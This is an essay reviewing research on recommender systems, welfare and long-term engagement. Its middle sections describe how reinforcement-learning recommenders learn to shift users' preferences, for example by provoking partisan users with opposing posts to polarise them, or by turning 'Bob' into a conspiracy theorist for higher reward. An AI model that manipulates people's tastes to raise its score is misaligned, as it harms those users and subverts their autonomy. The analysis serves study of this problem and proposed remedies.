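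Some people will object that it is paternalistic to call any of this time excess, since no one can say that a tired person who watches celebrity videos for an hour should have read a book instead. Kleinberg and colleagues take a side by treating what customers prefer on reflection as their actual preferences. But people can be too hard on themselves when they reflect, and feel guilty about harmless pleasures. On this view, a company that goes by what customers do is at least not imposing its own idea of how they should spend their time.

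The time-limit experiment offers a partial answer, because the participants made the judgement themselves. They chose their own limits, and the roughly 42% who had expressed no wish to change their phone use could carry on as before. Ranking by watch time isn't neutral either, since it counts an hour the same whether or not the customer wanted to spend it. But leaving the decision to customers doesn't help everyone, because participants consistently underestimated their future use of the apps, and some of the people who would benefit most from a limit may not think they need one.

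Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features from addictive ones by what people would choose in advance. A funnier series and an autoplay button might each add an hour to Ines's viewing. If she were planning her week, she might set aside more time for the series but turn autoplay off. Courts have begun to deal with similar questions. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages.

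### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Estimates of a platform's consumer surplus usually assume that everyone else keeps using it. Suppose Ines would want £40 to leave a social network for a month, because her hiking friends arrange their trips there. These estimates count the £40 as a benefit of the network. But if all her friends left too, they would arrange their trips some other way, and she might even pay £10 for them all to leave together. Much of the £40 would then compensate her for being left out, which would happen only because her friends still use the network.

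In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report experiments about TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real incentives. By the usual measure, both platforms made students better off, but the effect on welfare was negative once the researchers counted the harm that a platform does to people who don't use it. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer it not to exist. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter article about an earlier version of the study, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users feel worse off because of the platforms.

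Students can be caught in this trap even if they have good self-control. Each may have thought carefully and concluded, correctly, that staying is better than being the only one to leave. Her engagement shows that she prefers to use the platform while others use it, but not whether she is glad it exists. A feed that followed her reflective preferences perfectly would still leave her in the trap, and might strengthen it by giving her friends more reason to stay.

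The two problems can also make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse draws in her friends, they may form habits of their own. The results for students may not hold for people whose social lives depend less on a single group. The experiments also measured the value of whole platforms, not the effect of their ranking systems.

### Gains for shoppers

Ines won't lose friends if she doesn't buy a headlamp, so a shop is less likely to create this kind of trap. She also has to pay for the headlamp, which gives her a reason to reflect before buying it. Engagement is therefore likely to be a better proxy for welfare when it is measured by purchases rather than time spent.

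The retail experiment in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, which replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings, fits this expectation. Suppose the bestseller list leads Ines to buy a £40 headlamp worth £50 to her, while personalised rankings lead her to buy a £45 one worth £65 to her. The shop's sales rise by £5 and her surplus rises from £10 to £20. The study found substantial gains in consumer surplus, although, as Uğurel and Yabe note, some customers gained more than others. Customers whose tastes already match the bestseller list presumably have the least to gain.

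This is the best evidence here that a system can raise both engagement and welfare, because the researchers compared two ways of ranking the same shop's products. But the estimate of surplus is based on what people chose, so it would count even the headlamp that Ines bought late at night and regretted as a gain.

A shop could look for such mistakes in its records of returns. If a new ranking raises orders from 100 to 110 and customers return the same share as before, the extra orders are probably about as good as the old ones. But if returns rise from 10 to 18, customers keep 92 purchases instead of 90, and most of the apparent gain disappears. This check would still miss purchases that customers regret but keep, such as Ines's headlamp.

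## Why would a system learn to shift preferences, and can a better objective prevent it?

A shop can get more clicks from Ines by finding things that suit her better or, if it can change her tastes, by making her easier to please. A click counts the same either way, so a system that maximises clicks over a long period may learn to change her tastes without being asked to.

Suppose the shop stocks far more camping equipment than baking equipment. Ines clicks on five items a week when her page mixes the two. If the page showed only camping equipment, she would click on four items a week for the first four weeks, then become a keen camper and click on seven a week. Over H weeks, where H is more than four, the mixed page gets 5H clicks and the camping page gets 16 + 7(H − 4), or 7H − 12. The camping page gets more clicks in total once H exceeds six. Over a year, it gets 352 clicks, compared with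 260 for the mixed page.

H is the system's horizon, or how far into the future it counts rewards when choosing an action. Systems with long horizons usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most total reward. Here, that sequence starts with four weeks of worse recommendations.

A system that looks only one step ahead can also change Ines's tastes. It shows her tents because they are likely to get a click today, and her growing taste for tents is a side effect. But it will never accept fewer clicks today to change what she clicks on next month. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) base a definition on this difference in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, under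 the same training, if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

Ines might end up with the same tastes in both cases, but the remedies differ. Engineers can try to remove a system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) often prefer this approach, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

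### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's frame of mind, θ, meaning anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.

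The score for a step is then

R_θ(s, a, s′),

where the system takes action a in state s and the world moves to state s′. An action can change θ as well as s. Each frame of mind has its own reward function, so the model can represent what Ines thinks today of a recommendation she would receive as a different sort of person.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. His scores depend on his frame of mind:

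| Bob's frame of mind | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the system shows him conspiracy theories in every round, the first round scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total over H rounds is

−100 + 100(H − 1).

This is positive once H exceeds two. Doing nothing earns 10H, which is more than influence earns over two rounds (20 against 0) but less over three rounds (30 against 100) and ten rounds (100 against 800).

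This calculation uses what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which the person's frame of mind at each moment supplies the score for that moment:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

A recommender that adds up clicks over time implicitly scores each recommendation by the preferences the customer has when she sees it, because each click reflects her preferences at the time.

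The paper proves that the problem extends beyond Bob's particular numbers in simple cases with two frames of mind and no way back from the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per round after changing the person than it ever could without changing her, then changing her is the best policy over a long enough horizon, because the gain recurs every round and eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss.

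Bob gains more points as a conspiracy theorist than he lost at the start, but a defender of real-time reward can conclude that he is better off only by assuming that a point means the same to both Bobs. If the natural Bob dislikes the prospect so much, he could score it far below −100, in proportion to how long it would last. The other Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

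Real-time reward can lead a system to act against a preference that never changes. Suppose someone scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one frame of mind, and 25 and 20 in another, so she prefers inaction by five points in both. Influence moves her into the higher-scoring frame of mind and keeps her there. If she starts in the lower-scoring one, five rounds of inaction total 25 points, whereas four rounds of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The system would therefore influence her, even though she objects to this both before and after it changes her.

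### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

A system with a horizon of one round would leave the natural Bob alone. Shortening the horizon can prevent influence in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system that looks only a few steps ahead can't discover them. Others are possible within the horizon but reduce the system's reward at first and don't make up the loss in time.

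However, a short horizon can also hide the delayed downsides of influence. Suppose a misleading headline gets two clicks today where an honest one would get one, but the disillusioned reader clicks only half as often from then on. Over H rounds, starting with the misleading headline gets 2 + 0.5(H − 1) clicks, while using only honest headlines gets H. The misleading start gets more clicks if H is one or two, and fewer if H is more than three. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. A longer horizon might solve that problem but reward the system for encouraging compulsive viewing, which takes longer to establish.

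It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. A video service might pick each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last if she watches it. The system makes one choice at a time, without planning a sequence, but its predictions come from sessions in which earlier versions of the system chose all the later videos. Each time engineers retrain it, it learns the value of a video given what the previous version tended to show next, and then improves on that version's choices. With accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning would find. The effective horizon is therefore the length of a session, or a year if the system predicts whether the customer will still be there in a year. In practice, predictions are imperfect, audiences change, and many services adjust the final list for variety. Carroll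 and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these factors limit the effect.

Krueger and colleagues found another way a system can end up with a long horizon. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve a system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to do so. To test for this, they made software play a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. Software that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and with simple training it almost never did.

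The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only the current round's reward, but in large populations many now cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in one round had a better start in the next, so it was more likely to be copied. Even without population-based training, a common method called Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and the method wrongly attributed that reward to the current move.

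By the same logic, a company could select for influence on preferences without using reinforcement learning. If it runs two versions of a one-step recommender for several months and keeps whichever gets more viewing, it may choose the one that happened to change its viewers' preferences more.

### What happened in simulations

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Reading about a topic made people more interested in it, and how often they used the service depended on how much its top story appealed to them. With population-based training, the system's predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left, so a system can become more accurate by losing people who are hard to predict.

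The extra change appeared only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, so tests on weaker systems may not reveal it. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between separate groups of readers, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans asked whether a reinforcement learning system would learn to tamper with users' preferences if it could. For each simulated user, their system made 30 recommendations, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. One strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on any others. Showing partisan users a post from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that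 exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them the left-wing posts that they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose tastes it had no useful way to change, mostly got centrist posts from the start. This contrast is good evidence that the system showed left-wing and right-wing users posts from the opposing side because doing so could polarise them.

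Provoking the user first can produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user if her tastes stayed the same. If provocation raised her chance of clicking to 75%, the last 15 posts alone would get about 11, and the first 15 would add a few more.

But a much simpler system, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best, got about as much engagement. Its random choices would have polarised people a little by accident. A company might therefore lose very little engagement by ruling tampering out. However, training produced tampering every time the researchers repeated it, so a company can't assume that a system will find the harmless strategy just because one exists.

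Some of the team behind the Bob example had already run a simulation of their own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented tastes as points on a circle and gave 1,000 simulated people similar tastes to begin with. People with certain other tastes made more predictable choices, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a system trained by reinforcement learning with one that looked a single step ahead:

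| Measure | One step ahead | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by people's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The same choices, by the tastes people started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% and concentrated people's tastes in one region of the circle. The choices they ended up making had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The company can't observe tastes directly, so it would see only the top row of the table.

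The researchers built all three simulations so that recommendations would change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will be like that. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. They can't show how often one exists with real customers, or how much a company would gain from using it.

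In 2024, it was still unclear whether reinforcement-learning recommenders in use learn to influence customers in harmful ways over the long term, according to the paper with the Bob example. One sign would be a system that repeatedly shows customers things they are unlikely to click on. Exploration looks similar, but it should become rarer as the system learns a customer's tastes. If these recommendations continue for people whose tastes the system already predicts well, and their engagement later rises, preference tampering becomes a more likely explanation.

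### Eight candidate objectives

If adding up scores as they arrive creates the incentive, a different way of adding them up might remove it. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in whose scores they count. The third column of the table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the horizon is long.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob | How it can fail |
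|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | It pays to turn people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The final person's, for every step | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | Any change counts as a success if the person ends up approving of it |
| Initial reward | The original person's, for every step | Leaves him alone | It can lock people into old preferences |
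| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | It can't value improvements on how people would have developed anyway, and may still push them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | It may permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person's, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
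| Privileged reward | Those of one frame of mind that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that frame of mind |
| ParetoUD | Those of every frame of mind the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. With a horizon of a single round, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100, because final reward evaluates the step using the preferences Bob has after it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

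Initial reward judges outcomes by the preferences a person started with, so a system gains nothing by changing them. This works if Bob starts with his natural preferences. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he stopped believing the theories, the system would try to change him back, against his current wishes. Updating the preferences periodically may not help, because a Bob whom the system has kept as a conspiracy theorist will ask for more of the same.

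A shop that judged everything by the tastes Ines had when she joined would have a similar problem. If she took up cycling five years later because a friend lent her a bicycle, the shop would give almost no weight to her clicks on bicycle lamps. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this objection to any system that relies on a fixed model of a user's tastes. Solving the problem would require a way to distinguish changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

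Maximising initial reward can even push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and scores it at −10 in every round, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original preferences favoured it. Natural-shift reward and myopic reward lead to the same result.

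ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy qualifies only if the person would consider it at least as good as inaction in every frame of mind they could reach. The system must pick a qualifying policy that it can't improve by the standards of one frame of mind without making it worse by the standards of another. Suppose someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would consider either one better than staying undecided, so the system may encourage her to choose one. For Bob, only inaction qualifies.

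In the paper's last complication, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised and has more energy, she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" replacing "natural" and "energised" replacing "conspiracy theorist".

Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But no objective that uses only the scores, the actions and their effects can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. A richer model might include what distinguishes the cases, such as how the influence works or whether the person has the facts. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that influences people in thousands of ways at once. A better objective can therefore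 prevent particular kinds of influence, but designers must still decide which kinds are acceptable.

### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose a year of tent recommendations has turned Ines into a keen camper who no longer bakes. She says she is happy with the change, but if the shop had asked her a year ago whether she wanted it, she would have said no.

One reason to trust the later Ines is that she knows what camping is like, while the earlier Ines was guessing. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off in their own later judgement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that a nudge might succeed only because it changed that judgement, as it did with Bob. He suggests a stricter test, which requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD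 as a generalisation of this idea. It protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects every time until she has exercised.

The social theorist Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it, gives another reason to doubt the later judgement. One example is sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have. If that is why Ines lost interest in baking, her contentment is poor evidence that she lost nothing. But her earlier judgement isn't necessarily free of influence either. She may have been indifferent to cycling only because no one had offered her a bicycle.

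She also can't settle the matter by judging her life as a whole, with no special regard for any moment in it. Parfit considered this idea and rejected it as impractical because people always judge from some particular time. The present-aim theory, which he also discussed, holds that it is rational to act on one's current aims, without giving special weight to later ones. This theory is close to initial reward, and it leads to the unhappy poet.

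Welfare economists have tried to weigh the two judgements against each other. In 1953, John Harsanyi based welfare under changing tastes on what people say they prefer, which requires a common scale for judgements made before and after the change. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took a similar approach in 1971. Elster later questioned von Weizsäcker's assumptions, partly because it isn't clear which perspective should count or who has the right to decide. Pettigrew more recently proposed taking a weighted average of what a person values at different times. With an average, Ines's values at any one time don't decide everything, but someone must still set the weights. If she revises them at each decision, she may keep abandoning her own plans.

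George Stigler and Gary Becker avoided the problem in 1977 by treating tastes as stable and attributing changes in behaviour to people's incomes and what they have accumulated. On this view, Ines might enjoy camping more because she has become better at it. Her tastes would not have changed, so there would be only one set to satisfy. This explanation fits some cases well, but the shop would still have influenced which skills she acquired, and she might have got more out of learning to bake.

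### Does it matter how the change came about?

If neither the customer's earlier self nor her later self is a reliable judge, how her preferences changed may matter more than what they became. Ines might have come to love camping because she borrowed a tent, spent a wet weekend in it and unexpectedly enjoyed herself, or because the shop hid everything else from her for a year. Her tastes and satisfaction could be the same in both cases, but only the second looks like manipulation.

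*Recognising the importance of preference change* distinguishes meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be, from preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone might wish to enjoy classical music, which is a meta-preference, and still object to a streaming service that secretly trained her to enjoy it. The paper cites Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because it prevents them from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Learning, or deliberately working on one's own character, doesn't have this problem.

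This helps distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana has asked for a trainer and can see what each nudge is for, she is using the system to change herself. The same isn't true of Bob if he doesn't know that his feed is selecting conspiracy theories because they will make him easier to engage.

But people are unaware of the causes of many of their tastes, including harmless ones. Ines may like a song because it was playing in a café on a good day. If every unnoticed influence were wrong, much of ordinary life would be too, so anyone who holds this view must also explain what makes hidden influence objectionable. One possibility, suggested by Sunstein, is that it bypasses her capacity to reflect. This test is hard to apply to a page of tents, because Ines can think about the tents as much as she likes but can't think about the bread tins that are missing from the page.

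It is also unclear what a page without influence would look like, since a shop has to show something. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop naturally. But in the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, random recommendations draw everyone towards the average of the catalogue, which is itself an influence.

Some philosophers and economists appeal instead to idealised preferences, those a person would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. *Recognising the importance of preference change* objects that these conditions already favour one kind of judgement. Some people feel most themselves when acting on emotion and may not accept what a calm, fully informed version of them would choose, so whether to defer to that version is itself a matter of preference.

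Engineers could try to include the process of preference change in the objective. In the dynamic-reward model, people score actions and their results, but they can't directly score a move from one frame of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting them, so that Bob could score becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as being shown the material. But a system that maximised those scores might learn to change how people feel about being changed. The economist David George has argued that when people's ordinary preferences shift, their preferences about those preferences usually don't shift with them, which would give designers something more stable to rely on. His argument concerns preference change in general, though, and it may not hold for a system that gets a higher score by shifting both.

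## How does serving a lasting relationship differ from winning the next transaction?

A system that counts orders treats the headlamp that Ines bought late at night and regretted as a success. But if the purchase annoys her so much that she buys her next tent elsewhere, the shop has lost a customer. The shop could instead set the system to maximise the shop's earnings from her over all the years she might stay. That should be better for Ines too, as long as customers leave companies that treat them badly.

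### Discrete and relational exchange

Marketing scholars distinguished these two aims long before shops used machine learning. In a 1987 article that a Brazilian journal later reprinted as *Desenvolvimento dos relacionamentos entre comprador e vendedor*, Dwyer, Schurr and Oh complained that too many marketing strategies treated exchanges as discrete events rather than as ongoing relationships. They drew on the work of the contract law scholar Ian Macneil.

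A discrete exchange is separate from any other dealings between buyer and seller. A driver who stops at an unfamiliar petrol station pays, leaves and never thinks of it again. According to Sheth and Shah, who review the distinction, the two sides must ignore each other's identity, or a relationship would start to form. In a relational exchange, both sides judge each dealing by their shared history and the dealings they expect in future.

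By this standard, a personalised page is never a purely discrete exchange, because the shop uses Ines's identity and history to fill it. Vargo (2026), in *Service-Dominant Logic in the AI Era*, argues more generally that AI exemplifies the relational processes through which services create value, rather than disrupting them. But a shop can draw on ten years of a customer's history and still aim only to win the next order.

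In the best-known theory of commercial relationships, Robert Morgan and Shelby Hunt argued that these relationships succeed through trust and commitment. They tested the idea on data from tyre retailers, and their 1994 summary appears in Oxford University Press' *Research Insight 12.2*. *Trust, Commitment, and Loyalty*, a textbook chapter, divides trust into two beliefs. Credibility is the belief that a partner can do what it promises, and benevolence is the belief that it cares about one's welfare and won't take unfair advantage. Ines may be sure that the shop knows which tent would suit her and still doubt that it would recommend that tent over a more profitable one.

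The chapter also gives a simple rule for when to rely on somebody. If relying on a partner brings a gain of G when the partner behaves well and a loss of L when it doesn't, then relying is worthwhile when the chance of good behaviour, p, satisfies

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose taking the shop's advice without checking it saves Ines £10 worth of time if the advice is good and costs her £40 if it is bad. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if she is more than 80% sure the advice is good. If the late-night headlamp lowers her confidence from 85% to 75%, she will start checking every recommendation, and the shop will lose much of its influence over her larger purchases.

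Customers don't always want a relationship. Sheth and Shah, who write mainly about companies buying from other companies, expect buyers to prefer one when a purchase is risky or needs installation and support. For cheap, interchangeable goods, they expect buyers to prefer being free to switch sellers. Ines might welcome ongoing advice about mountain equipment from a shop that remembers her boots, but want no further contact with a shop that sold her a bread tin.

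### What a customer is worth over time

Customer lifetime value is the total that a company expects to earn from a customer before she leaves. In the simplest version, she brings in m every month and stays from each month to the next with probability r, so her expected value is

m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r).

Suppose the shop can choose between two policies. The first uses countdown clocks and late-night offers, earns £12 a month from each customer and keeps 90% of them from month to month. The second does without them, earns £10 and keeps 95%. A customer under the first policy stays for ten months on average and is worth £120. Under the second she stays for 20 months and is worth £200. A system scored on the next sale would pick the first policy, and for a long time the accounts would seem to support it:

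| Months since joining | Total from the first policy | Total from the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12.00 | £10.00 |
| 2 | £22.80 | £19.50 |
| 6 | £56.23 | £52.98 |
| 9 | £73.51 | £73.95 |
| 24 | £110.43 | £141.60 |
| No limit | £120.00 | £200.00 |

The second policy doesn't catch up until the ninth month. An experiment that compared only earnings would have to run that long to pick the better policy, far longer than the 60-day holdback test at Netflix or the twelve-day test at Digitec Galaxus.

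A company can decide sooner if it measures retention directly, because the difference between 90% and 95% monthly retention shows up after a month. Even a rise from 95% to 96% increases a customer's value from £200 to £250, but the shop would need about 6,700 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it in one month.

The formula assumes that earnings and retention stay constant, but the least attached customers tend to leave first, so retention usually rises among those who remain. The formula also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to later earnings and would narrow the gap between the two policies.

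Lifetime value measures how much Ines is worth to the shop and leaves out how much she benefits from it. A longer horizon also gives a system more time to profit from changing her tastes, as in Bob's case.

### Learning from an outcome that arrives late

A system that learns from clicks gets feedback in seconds, but the company has to wait two months to see whether a customer has stayed that long. By then she has seen thousands of recommendations, and the company can't easily tell which of them led her to stay.

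Spotify faced this problem with new podcasts. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, wanted to recommend shows that people would keep listening to over the next 60 days. Waiting to measure this would leave the system without data on a new show for the full 60 days, but going by first-day listening would favour shows that people try once and abandon.

The solution uses each day's listening as it comes in. A listener who returns on the second, fifth and ninth days is already more likely to be a regular in the second month. The system starts with an estimate of how well a new show will do, based on the complete records of older shows. It then updates the estimate and its uncertainty every day. Say older shows averaged eight days of listening per person, and the first week's data for a new show point to 14. If the two sources are equally reliable, the new estimate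 is 11, halfway between them. As more days come in, the new show's data count for more and the estimate moves closer to them.

The system chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a value for each candidate from a probability distribution that reflects its current estimate and uncertainty, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with a mediocre but very uncertain estimate sometimes draws a high value, so the system keeps exploring it, whereas a greedy system always recommends the show with the highest current estimate.

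Zhang and colleagues prove that the method can make good choices before any 60-day result exists, as long as early listening carries enough information about later listening. In a large randomised test, it did significantly better than a version that didn't use the partial results, and Spotify now uses it for recommendations to hundreds of millions of people. The method depends on new shows following the patterns of old ones, but a daily news podcast and a ten-part serial could look alike in their first week. It also measures success by continued listening, which might come from enjoyment or habit.

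Pinterest, a service where people collect images, looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts whether someone will come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict which people would do so from their activity on the day between the two periods, starting with 174 measures such as clicks, saves and searches.

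When the model compared a person who became a regular with one who didn't, it ranked the regular as more likely to return 65–70% of the time. That is weak for judging individuals but enough to compare the measures. Some popular signals were misleading. People who clicked a lot or touched on many subjects were more likely to return, but only because they had seen more pins. With the number of pins seen held constant, both behaviours predicted a lower chance of return. Saving pins and exploring several subjects in depth still predicted a higher one.

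Part of this could reflect why people came. Someone planning a wedding will save a lot of pins and come back often, whatever the system recommends. Some of the evidence is observational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the randomised tests matter more.

They turned the findings into three "downstream rewards", which give a recommendation credit for what follows it. One rewards the later actions in a visit, with less credit for more distant ones:

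reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ of the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and each useful action is worth one point, a pin that leads immediately to a save and two steps later to a download earns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 points. Another reward is a penalty for pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The third gives extra weight to pins that a person engages with outside her established interests. In tests on the home feed, each of which ran for about a month on 1.5% of traffic, all three raised the number of successful sessions, meaning visits that include at least one action such as a save, search or click:

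| Reward added | Successful sessions | Total time spent | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later actions in the visit | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

Pinterest at first penalised any pin that people closed within a second without doing anything further. The home feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement fell among less regular users. These users browse differently, and a half-second cut-off worked better for them. A proxy for retention can therefore work on average and still drive some customers away. Pinterest discovered this only because it kept measuring after the early results looked good.

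Wang and colleagues describe their aim as long-term value, but their tests lasted weeks, and weekly users rose by around a tenth of a percent. They also report that deeper actions go with longer visits, and that people return sooner after longer visits, typically by two or three hours. The same pattern would appear if the pins had simply become harder to stop browsing. With the penalty in place, people hid and reported fewer pins, which is modest evidence that the feed became more pleasant as well as better at keeping them there.

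### Advertising and the trouble with short tests

Advertising offers cleaner evidence on long-term effects because a company can add ads whenever it likes, which raises revenue immediately but usually annoys people a little. Hohnhold and O'Brien warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the effect a company sees during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour in response.

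In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied clicks on the ads that accompany Google search results. They call a growing tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness" and the reverse "ads sightedness". To measure these, they showed two groups different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

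Suppose a search engine shows 20% more ads and its revenue rises by 20% at first. If people then learn to ignore ads and click on each one 20% less often, revenue falls to 96% of its original level (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). *Focus on the Long-term*, a post by the blogger glinden (2022), reports that Google concluded it would earn more in the long run by showing fewer ads, and cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%. One reason is that showing more ads means using worse ones.

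*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service. The experiment assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups for 21 months. The groups heard different numbers of ads, with the highest group hearing more than twice as many as the lowest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have indicated.

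A difference that large can reverse a decision. If Pandora played 2% more ads an hour and listening fell by 1% in the first month, listeners would hear about 1% more ads that month. If listening eventually fell by 3%, they would hear about 1% fewer than before the change.

A second Pandora experiment changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions, which some people buy to avoid the extra ads, took less than six months. A company that ended the test after six months would have seen the full change in subscriptions but only part of the change in listening.

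These delayed losses don't occur everywhere. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, found that ads on LinkedIn had a much smaller impact in the long term than in the short term. Perhaps people who need the site for their careers put up with more than people who want background music. Facebook showed no ads to a small random group of users for years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how researchers used this group to measure the ads' effect on welfare, by offering people real money to give up Facebook. Users with and without ads valued a month of Facebook about equally, at roughly $32, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of about $3. Either the ads bothered people very little or useful ads made up for the rest.

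Google and its users both gained when the company took a longer view, because showing fewer ads raised revenue and made the page cleaner. But a company can also use the same kind of evidence to find out how much its customers will tolerate. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that one reason most platforms rely on ads is that users are more sensitive to prices in money than to ads. If so, a platform can add a lot of ads before users' annoyance shows up in its retention figures.

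Goli (2023) uses the second Pandora experiment to explore personalised versioning. A company offers a free version with ads and a paid version without, and sets the number of ads on the free version separately for each customer. It can then play more ads to the people most likely to pay to avoid them. This could raise long-term revenue by making the free service worse for these customers.

### Why people stay

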